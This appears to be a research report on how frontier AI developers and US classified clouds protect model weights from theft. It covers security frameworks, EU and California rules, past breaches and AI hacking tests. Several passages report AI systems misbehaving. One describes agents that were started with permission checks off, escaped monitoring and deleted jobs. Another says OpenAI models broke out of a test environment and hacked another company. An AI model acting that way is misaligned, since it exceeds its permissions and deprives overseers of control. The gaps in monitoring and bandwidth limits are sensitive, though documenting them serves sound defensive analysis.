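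In February 2025 Microsoft planned to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. For models in its top category, critical risk, it said security practices needed more work. Amazon's framework from the same month relied heavily on AWS's general protections, such as Nitro. Meta promised to limit access to its riskiest models to a small group and to protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition gives Meta wide discretion. At the time, anyone could download the weights of Meta's main models, so theft mattered less to Meta than it does now that it also sells closed models.

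### Who limits outbound bandwidth?

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer using bandwidth limits. It introduced them in May 2025, when it first applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the limits as preliminary. Anthropic expected to eventually lower them enough that a thief who had broken into much of its system would still struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed.

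By February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that its bandwidth limits make theft slower and easier to detect. It hasn't published the maximum speed they allow, so outsiders can't work out whether copying a model would take hours or months. It says the limits apply at the network level, but not whether hardware enforces them.

Anthropic has since set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This stops connections that nobody needs, whereas a bandwidth limit would only slow them. The limit still matters for the connections Anthropic has to allow, because a thief would try to use one of those.

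OpenAI restricts outbound traffic by default when it runs models in sandboxes (isolated test environments), but mentions no speed cap on the connections it permits. It also rate-limits the interfaces to unreleased weights. Microsoft's 2025 framework named physical bandwidth limits between weights and the outside world as a likely future requirement for critical-risk models.

### Which attackers do the companies leave out?

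| Company | Attackers it says it aims to resist | Attackers it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Most criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders | States that target it specifically, about ten groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI (2026) | None named | None named |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Those matching RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | None named |
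| Microsoft (2025) | Most cybercrime groups and insider threats, for high-risk models | None named; requirements for critical-risk models unsettled |
| Amazon and Meta (2025) | No specific class | None named |

Anthropic looks weakest in this table mostly because it is the most open. A company that names no attacker hasn't promised to stop any.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. This broad definition includes an ordinary researcher or administrator on a team with such access, even one with no special skill at spying. The need for a second person's approval should still hinder such an insider.

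The definition also doesn't settle whether a hyperscaler's staff count as insiders. Some of them run the services that load Claude's weights, so on a literal reading Anthropic's security standard excludes them too. A narrower reading would exclude only staff with permission to handle the weights, and a technician who only has physical access to the servers would remain in scope. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity with one sentence, and it matters a great deal because the company stores its models in three other companies' clouds.

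### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, so a developer that rents the building still has this duty. The category normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to impose fines was due to start a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

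The Act doesn't define "adequate", so most developers rely on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and Meta refused, though Meta still has to comply with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security asks developers to do the following:

- Set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, including outside attackers not backed by a state, and insiders.
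- Keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- Encrypt stored and moving weights with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only into temporary memory.
- Use confidential computing while the model runs, where appropriate.
- Let only necessary staff into data centres, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices.
- Review access to the weights at least every six months, and have outsiders test the defences.

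These duties continue until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. If someone steals weights in a serious breach, the developer must send the Commission a first report within five days.

Several headings in OpenAI's framework closely follow the code's, and OpenAI describes the document as its public summary for the EU. OpenAI names no attackers in the summary, although the code requires a security goal that names them. It may have named them in the fuller version it gives the Commission, so European officials may know more about OpenAI's defences than its customers do.

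### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must each publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably means unpublished, so it would cover the weights of a model that people can use only through a website.

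The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't specify any particular control. The requirement makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague. That may explain OpenAI's broad wording, though there could be other reasons, such as not wanting to help attackers.

California's reporting rule has a larger gap. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign government could apparently steal a complete model without the developer having to report it under that provision. The EU code is much stronger on this point.

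Neither set of rules requires protection against the most capable states. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US compliance schemes in fields such as nuclear power and health care, then compared four ways of overseeing AI developers. They rated self-regulation low for security. Only government-enforced standards got a high rating, and they expected these to be the most expensive for industry. Under such standards, the government would inspect sites and run its own penetration tests, neither of which California's law provides for.

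### Which promises have held up?

Anthropic appears to have carried out some of the non-binding plans for ASL-3 that it published in October 2024, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plans included approval by several people, temporary access and approved software on staff devices, and versions of all three appear in its 2026 accounts. The plans also included decoy weights to attract intruders and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. The February list of "notable" controls mentions neither, but it isn't a complete list.

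Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released its first model under that standard. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, whereas the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The change was significant for weight security because the newly excluded insiders are the people who can copy a model most easily, although Anthropic called the revision minor.

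In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the fixed lists of controls for each level, which it had found too rigid. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve safeguards against state-level attackers. This position is more realistic than promising such safeguards, but it gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the company to.

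The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level of capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that edition, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified what those safeguards would be. OpenAI still had no detailed rules for such a model in August 2026, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and said it was rewriting the framework.

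Developers now give AI agents access to the same clusters as staff, which has exposed another weakness. The security blog's summary of Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the logs nor the automated monitors covered this employee's use of AI, so Anthropic learned of the agents only from the damage. The company doesn't say that the agents touched any weights. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked them, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use on sensitive clusters. OpenAI says it monitors every agentic use of Astra, including in training.

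Outsiders have checked only parts of this. SOC 2 and ISO auditors examine controls that the company has largely chosen itself. A researcher from METR, an independent AI testing organisation, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise did not test the controls that protect the weights. In its August report, Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten weight controls and did not identify which six. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

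The most direct outside assessment became public on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times cited two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic who said both companies were at or just below RAND's SL3 (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's report. Outside reviewers could have missed good controls that Anthropic keeps secret, or weaknesses that only its staff can see. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic supported the main finding in its August report, where it said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods.

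If the reviewers and Thiergart's May 2025 guess are both roughly right, the two leading companies have raised their security by less than one level in a year and a half, while their models have become far more valuable to steal.

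## Which frontier models already run in classified clouds?

Since 2024, the US government has put copies of several frontier models on classified networks, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As far as is known, the developers trained the models elsewhere and delivered finished weights.

| Model | First announced | Host and network | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, later GPT-5.2 | May 2024 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud; GPT-5.2 also in its Secret cloud | GPT-5.2 arrived in January 2026 |
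| Anthropic's Claude | November 2024 | AWS, at Secret (IL6) and probably higher | The Defense Department had replaced about 90% of it by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's o3 | August 2025 | Venado, a government supercomputer on a classified network | Still in use in early 2026 |
| Google's Gemini | August 2025 | Google's air-gapped product | On sale; classified use unconfirmed |
| ChatGPT and xAI's Grok | 2026 | Palantir's Maven system | In use in September 2026 |

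### The deployments of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4 into its air-gapped Top Secret cloud for the Defense Department. Officials still had to accredit the tool before anyone at the Pentagon could use it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). A Microsoft executive said GPT-4 was the first major language model to run fully disconnected from the internet, Fortune (2024) reported. Microsoft runs the cloud and hosts OpenAI's models, so it presumably holds the weights. Neither company seems to have said whether OpenAI's staff can access them there.

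Anthropic's models entered classified work through Palantir, a US company that makes data-analysis software for the military. In November 2024 the two companies and AWS announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude in Palantir's IL6 environment, which runs on AWS. By June 2025 Anthropic also had custom models called Claude Gov, trained to handle classified material that the ordinary Claude might refuse. Anthropic told The Washington Times (2025) that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, which suggests Top Secret systems. In February 2026 Anthropic said that national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other work.

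OpenAI's other known classified installation is on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put o1, or another model in that series, on the machine. The laboratory said Venado would move to a classified network and serve its own researchers and those at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By late August, three weeks after GPT-5 came out, Venado was running o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), based partly on a visit that January, described the system as still in place, with access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data.

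At Los Alamos the government owns the machine, so OpenAI depends on the laboratory's guards and administrators to protect the weights. The public announcements don't cover who may read the weight files or how new versions arrive.

The evidence that Gemini runs in classified clouds is weaker. An agency could run it on a classified network through Google's air-gapped cloud, but it's unclear whether any does. In November 2025, GDIT (2025), the IT business of the defence contractor General Dynamics, said it would use Google Cloud's technology to bring AI to defence and intelligence agencies. The announcement described planned services and doesn't establish that Gemini runs on any particular classified system.

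### The removal of Claude in 2026

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

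On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length, gives the Department's reasons, which included Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's weights and safeguards. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding.

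The removal missed its 2 September deadline. About a week later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system, had moved months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael was describing classified systems, so both models presumably run on classified networks, though he didn't say who hosts them.

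The Department doesn't appear to have confirmed that it finished removing Claude. Most of the delay probably came from replacing Claude inside other software, since deleting files is quick. It also isn't public whether anyone has deleted the weights. An unused copy is as valuable to a thief as one in use, and people may watch it less closely.

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, in August 2026, but only for unclassified work.

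Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. A federal court in California set aside one designation in August 2026. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

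The exclusion therefore stands for now, but it covers only the Defense Department and the work contractors do for it. In April Anthropic could still work with other agencies, so Claude may remain on classified networks at an agency such as the CIA, though no one has publicly confirmed this.

### Who controls a copy behind the gap?

The lawsuit produced the clearest public account of who controls a model on a classified network. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ordered Anthropic to explain whether it could affect its models, or updates to them, before or after delivery. Anthropic replied that it can't control Claude, shut it down or see how people use it once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also can't run its usual monitoring software on the classified network. The Pentagon can test each model before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

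Anthropic gave this description of its own product as a litigant, with a strong interest in appearing powerless. But the description matches how AWS runs models for commercial customers, in accounts the developer can't access. Staff clearances don't seem to be the obstacle, because Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The court's majority accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude without a hidden switch, because the company trains later versions and the military can't keep using old models "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. The disagreement was about the law. The two sides' technical positions are compatible, since the developer loses control of the delivered copy but decides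 what goes into the next one.

Anthropic's own defences therefore don't protect its weights inside the air-gapped cloud. Its rule requiring a second employee's approval doesn't bind AWS's cleared administrators, and its alarms wouldn't go off if one of them copied the weights. The company might learn of a theft only if the government told it.

### How far the classified versions lag

The delay between a model's public release and its arrival on a classified network has shortened considerably across the three models with known dates, all from OpenAI.

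| Model | Public release | Announced on a classified network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | About 14 months, with accreditation still to come |
| o3 | April 2025 | August 2025 | About 4 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 weeks |

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, especially because Venado is a different kind of host. Los Alamos may also have installed o3 some time before announcing it. Anthropic hasn't published comparable dates for Claude Gov.

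Users of a classified cloud also fall further behind after a model arrives, because a model behind an air gap stays the same until someone delivers another. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly in July 2026. If a classified cloud still had GPT-5.2 then, its users were using a seven-month-old model.

Missing tools can matter more than an old model. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which offered no programming interface and no way to build agents. This is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil is unclassified, but classified clouds usually offer even fewer services.

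### Is there enough hardware to train a frontier model?

Hyperscalers don't publish how many accelerators their classified regions contain. AWS promised "comprehensive compute" when it launched its Secret-West region but gave no number. The best public comparison is Venado, which opened in April 2024 with Nvidia's GH200 chips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024).

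Venado has 2,560 GH200 chips. Project Rainier, the cluster that AWS built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in October 2025. Each Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the peak speed of a GH200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so Rainier had about 130 times Venado's computing power.

Venado's peak speed is about 2.5 × 10^18 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable rate for a well-run training job, it would take about four months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than three years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Training a current frontier model on Venado would therefore be impractical.

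Running a frontier model is much easier than training one. Each GH200 has at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fits on 11 chips. Venado could hold more than 200 copies, or somewhat fewer with memory set aside for users' requests. A classified site can therefore serve an up-to-date model to thousands of people with a small fraction of the hardware used to train it.

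It is unclear whether anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch in a classified region. OpenAI's models were trained outside, and Claude Gov probably was too. But the capacity of the hyperscalers' classified regions is secret, and an intelligence agency might not announce a training run. Agencies may also adapt finished models to classified data, which takes far less computing than training from scratch.

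### Plans for more capacity

Amazon's planned investment of up to $50 billion would greatly increase government capacity, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. At two kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and networking, that would power about 650,000 accelerators, more than Rainier had in October 2025. Amazon hasn't published how it will divide the capacity among the regions. If a third went to Top Secret, those regions would gain a little over 200,000 accelerators, which many agencies would share and which would probably sit at several sites.

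In 2026 Amazon also announced a $1 billion incentive programme to bring intelligence agencies into the cloud, and up to $20 million in credits over three years for defence customers. Neither offer adds data centres. Amazon suggests that contractors could use its classified infrastructure to train models on sensitive operational data.

On 30 July 2026, the AI cloud company CoreWeave announced a plan with Leidos, a US defence contractor, to offer AI computing to the Defense Department and intelligence agencies in data centres accredited as SCIFs. CoreWeave would supply the hardware and cloud software for training and running models. Leidos would help with accreditation and security design, and connect the service to agencies' existing systems.

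Under the plan, SCIFs would house the kind of cloud that commercial AI developers use. So far it is a statement of intent, and CoreWeave gave no site, opening date or number of chips. It said the computing would depend on agencies' needs and "federal appropriation priorities". The capacity would be dedicated to government work, so an AI developer couldn't use it to train a model for the public.

### Protecting one copy of many

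A copy of a model's weights in a classified region has the protection of that region's guards, cleared staff and air gap. The original weights, the checkpoints and every copy that serves the public stay in commercial data centres, so a thief can target any of those instead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing a model from its commercial sites and a 0.5% chance of stealing it from a classified region. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 5.5%, so adding a classified copy makes theft slightly more likely overall, even if the government guards it well. Making the classified region perfectly secure would reduce the total only to 5%, while halving the commercial risk would reduce it to about 3%.

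Custom models are a partial exception, since a thief who wanted Claude Gov would gain less from stealing an ordinary Claude. But Anthropic presumably made Claude Gov on its own systems and may have kept a copy there.

Classified hosting protects the government's prompts and documents, which is the main reason agencies want it. It offers less protection against sabotage, because the government could install weights that someone had already altered at a commercial site.

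To give the weights themselves this level of protection, a developer would have to train the model in a classified region and keep every copy there, so it could not sell the model through commercial clouds.

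## How has each kind of cloud fared against real attackers?

Training a model entirely inside a classified region would be worth the trouble only if those regions keep out attackers who get into commercial systems. Past intrusions provide some evidence, though few of the well-documented ones happened in a hyperscaler's cloud region. Most happened in office networks, at a software supplier or on classified networks older than the classified clouds. They are still relevant because the people who build and run clouds work on similar networks.

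| Incident | Way in | Time until detection | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, from November 2023 | Guessed password on an old test account | About seven weeks | Staff email, then some source code |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Not public | Not public | Technical details from an internal forum |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered software update | About nine months | Email and other unclassified data from federal agencies |
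| Classified military networks, 2008 | Infected flash drive | Probably months | None confirmed publicly |
| Teixeira leaks, 2022–23 | An insider's own account | More than a year | Hundreds of pages of classified documents |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. In late November 2023, the group tried common passwords on a limited number of Microsoft accounts, making few attempts to avoid detection, until one worked. The account belonged to an old test system and had no multi-factor sign-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024). But it had enough permissions to open corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The group apparently looked first for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

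Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems or AI systems. By March, Microsoft (2024) had found that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get further in and had reached some source code and internal systems. It still had no evidence that the group had compromised Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems.

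The missing control was multi-factor sign-in, which Microsoft already used elsewhere and which DISA requires for administrators even at IL2, the lowest Impact Level. A government authorisation wouldn't have helped, because it covers the authorised cloud and not a forgotten account on the corporate side. An IL6 region would have been much harder to reach from Microsoft's email, since the region's management plane sits inside a closed enclave. The stolen source code is a risk to both kinds of cloud, because they run much the same software.

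A hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023, but the public didn't learn of the breach until more than a year later. Executives hadn't told the public or the FBI because they believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data.

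Nobody has said which control failed. If the forum had been on a classified network, a hacker on the internet couldn't have reached it, but OpenAI's researchers would have had to hold their technical discussions on that isolated network, with the delays that brings. Reporting would also have been different, since US defence contractors must report a cyber incident that affects protected defence information within 72 hours.

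The closest known case to stealing a checkpoint from a hyperscaler's storage is the 2019 theft of records from Capital One, a US bank. That March, Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, used a misconfigured firewall in the bank's AWS account to obtain working credentials, then copied files on about 106 million people from object storage. The bank found out nearly four months later from an outsider's tip. Capital One had set up the firewall itself, and a customer in GovCloud could make the same mistake.

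### Have thieves taken any weights?

No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. People have leaked less closely guarded models at least three times:

- In October 2022 an intruder broke into code repositories at NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, and its image models soon circulated online.
- In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights for anyone to download.
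- In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed copy of one of its models.

In the LLaMA and Mistral cases, the developer had handed the files to an outside organisation. Stronger fences or better-vetted cloud administrators wouldn't have prevented those leaks. Commercial clouds now let customers release the decryption key only to attested machines, which would have made the leaks harder because the recipients could have run the model without being able to read the file.

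### SolarWinds

The US government blamed the SolarWinds attack on Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Microsoft attributes it to the group it now calls Midnight Blizzard. The group broke into SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors networks, and hid malicious code in an Orion update, which SolarWinds signed without noticing the code. About 18,000 customers installed the update from March 2020 onwards. The group then broke further into a much smaller number of them, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. At some of these, it forged sign-in tokens to read email in the cloud, as Storm-0558 later did at Microsoft.

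The government's intrusion-detection system missed the attack because it looked mainly for known patterns. FireEye, a private security company, discovered it in December 2020 after staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The Justice Department, one of the victims, said it had no indication that the attack had affected classified systems.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the malicious code. CISA had seen this work on some networks. Commercial customers can block these connections but often don't, and the agencies that lost data could have done so too. An air gap would also have kept the code from contacting its makers.

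### Two failures on classified networks

In 2010, William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the 2008 infection began when someone plugged a flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. A foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive, and the code spread across both unclassified and classified networks. NSA analysts found it that October, when it tried to send signals out of the Secret network. The air gap blocked a direct reply, but drives that staff moved between the two networks could have carried data out, though no public account confirms that they did.

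The clean-up took more than a year, and the military banned flash drives in the meantime. The ban didn't stop all use of removable media. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from the Secret network onto a rewritable CD.

Some commercial sites now have the control that was missing in 2008. Google removes or disables exposed ports on its servers, and Anthropic lets employees' devices run only approved software. Few companies did either in 2008, so the difference reflects changes in practice since then more than a commercial advantage.

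Jack Teixeira was an insider, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who held a Top Secret clearance because he helped maintain the networks. From early 2022 he shared intelligence in online chat groups, at first by typing it out and later by photographing printed pages at home. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the photographs spread to public sites. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

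The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had seen Jack Teixeira reading intelligence unrelated to his job, and that some supervisors deliberately failed to report everything they knew. Night-shift staff could also print from a Top Secret network without being monitored. Clearances, a secure room and rules on reporting suspicious behaviour were all in place, but these safeguards failed because the people around him didn't act.

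The just-in-time access that some commercial clouds use might have helped, because Teixeira could browse widely and was restricted mostly by instructions. His method of printing documents wouldn't work for weights, since a one-terabyte model would fill more than 300 million pages, but an administrator could copy the weights to a portable drive.

### What Mythos found in classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, so the account is second-hand. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

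An unnamed US official made a weaker claim to Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also described a red-team exercise, not an outside breach.

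The official's version is probably closer to what happened, because it distinguishes finding a flaw from using one, and the senator's brief remark may not. It isn't clear from either version where the model started. If the agencies ran it from inside their networks, it didn't have to cross the air gap, which is the hardest step for a foreign attacker. It also isn't public whether the tests included any hyperscaler's classified region.

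More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter, quoted by the Associated Press, that called Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". They were objecting to a government order that restricted foreign access to the models, not disputing the test. If they are right, other models could find the same flaws, which makes the test more worrying for classified networks.

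Even the weaker version matters for an air-gapped region, where a model could find flaws in hours but fixes arrive slowly.

### A simulated network with no planted way in

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test with much clearer conditions. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate account systems for the corporate, management and research sides, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that automatically blocks malicious programs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

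Each model started on one Linux machine with a network connection but no account on the company's systems. It had to extract the stored, scrambled password of the research side's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run. Constantin gives the counts in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

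| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out the conditions, several of which helped the models:

- No human or AI defenders were watching for the attack or responding to it.
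- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, as AISI had intended.
- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and also a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials.
- The software lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.

The models' results could also improve with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide, according to AISI.

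The router mistake makes it hard to say how the models would have done from the intended starting point. They still had to reach the research administrator's password, and did so by running experiments and building their own tools. An alert security team might have noticed a 15-hour attack, but it would have had less time to notice the fastest run, which took just over five hours.

The network resembles an AI developer's or contractor's offices more than a hyperscaler's cloud region. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI calls unusual today. Classified office networks may resemble it more closely, because they can't use internet sign-in services. An air gap would have kept the models from reaching such a network from outside, but not from attacking it once an accomplice had connected a machine to it.

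The result casts doubt on the budgets in RAND's 2024 scale, which allows its lowest class of attacker, an amateur, $1,000 and several days. Both Astra models usually needed less, though an amateur would still need a version without safeguards and initial access to the target. The test did not simulate weight theft, because the models didn't have to find weights or move terabytes of data past a bandwidth limit.

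Attackers are already using AI, mostly in uninventive ways. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen the increase since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved was new. An attack may not need a human attacker. In July, OpenAI said its own AI systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

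### Why incident counts can't rank the clouds

Counts of known breaches can mislead when comparing commercial and classified clouds, because the two differ in how often people attack them and how often the public learns of a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 serious attempts on commercial clouds, 1% succeed, and the public learns of 80% of the successes. That gives eight known breaches. If attackers make 20 attempts on classified clouds, 10% succeed, and the public learns of 20% of the successes, the expected number of known breaches is 0.4. Commercial clouds would have 20 times as many known breaches, even though an attempt on a classified cloud would be 10 times as likely to succeed.

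Both companies and governments have been slow to disclose intrusions. OpenAI kept its intrusion private for more than a year, and the Pentagon took almost two years to confirm the 2008 infection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the US think tank IAPS, noted that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents. The EU's code of practice has since narrowed that gap for serious breaches. An intelligence agency may have good reasons never to disclose a breach.

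Attackers also have different targets. A foreign intelligence service that wants diplomatic email will attack the systems that hold it, and its success there is weak evidence of how well another system protects model weights. Classified clouds had no frontier models to steal until Microsoft installed GPT-4 in 2024, so the lack of known weight thefts from them before then is no evidence of good security.

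Breach counts omit the breaches that defenders miss. IAPS says Chinese state groups have stayed inside critical US networks for months or years, and that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Better monitoring can make a cloud look less secure because it uncovers hidden breaches. The State Department, for example, found the Storm-0558 breach through its extra logs.

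A fairer comparison would have the same testers attack both kinds of cloud from the same starting points, with defenders present, and measure how often they got the weights out. The Defense Department can run penetration tests on the clouds it uses, but it publishes no results that would allow this comparison.

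## What would stop the most capable states, and what stands in the way?

No commercial or classified cloud has publicly shown that it could stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The most detailed public plan for a data centre that might stop one is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026. They assume an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and access that a state has developed over decades. The Task Force wants AI developers to be able to withstand that attacker by 2028 or 2029.

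About 100 people work on the technical side of the Task Force, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but notes that those thanked don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### A partial standard on top of IL6

The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The June 2026 edition by Thiergart and colleagues has 43 controls. Its architecture chapter, the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, describes the same measures as the March text.

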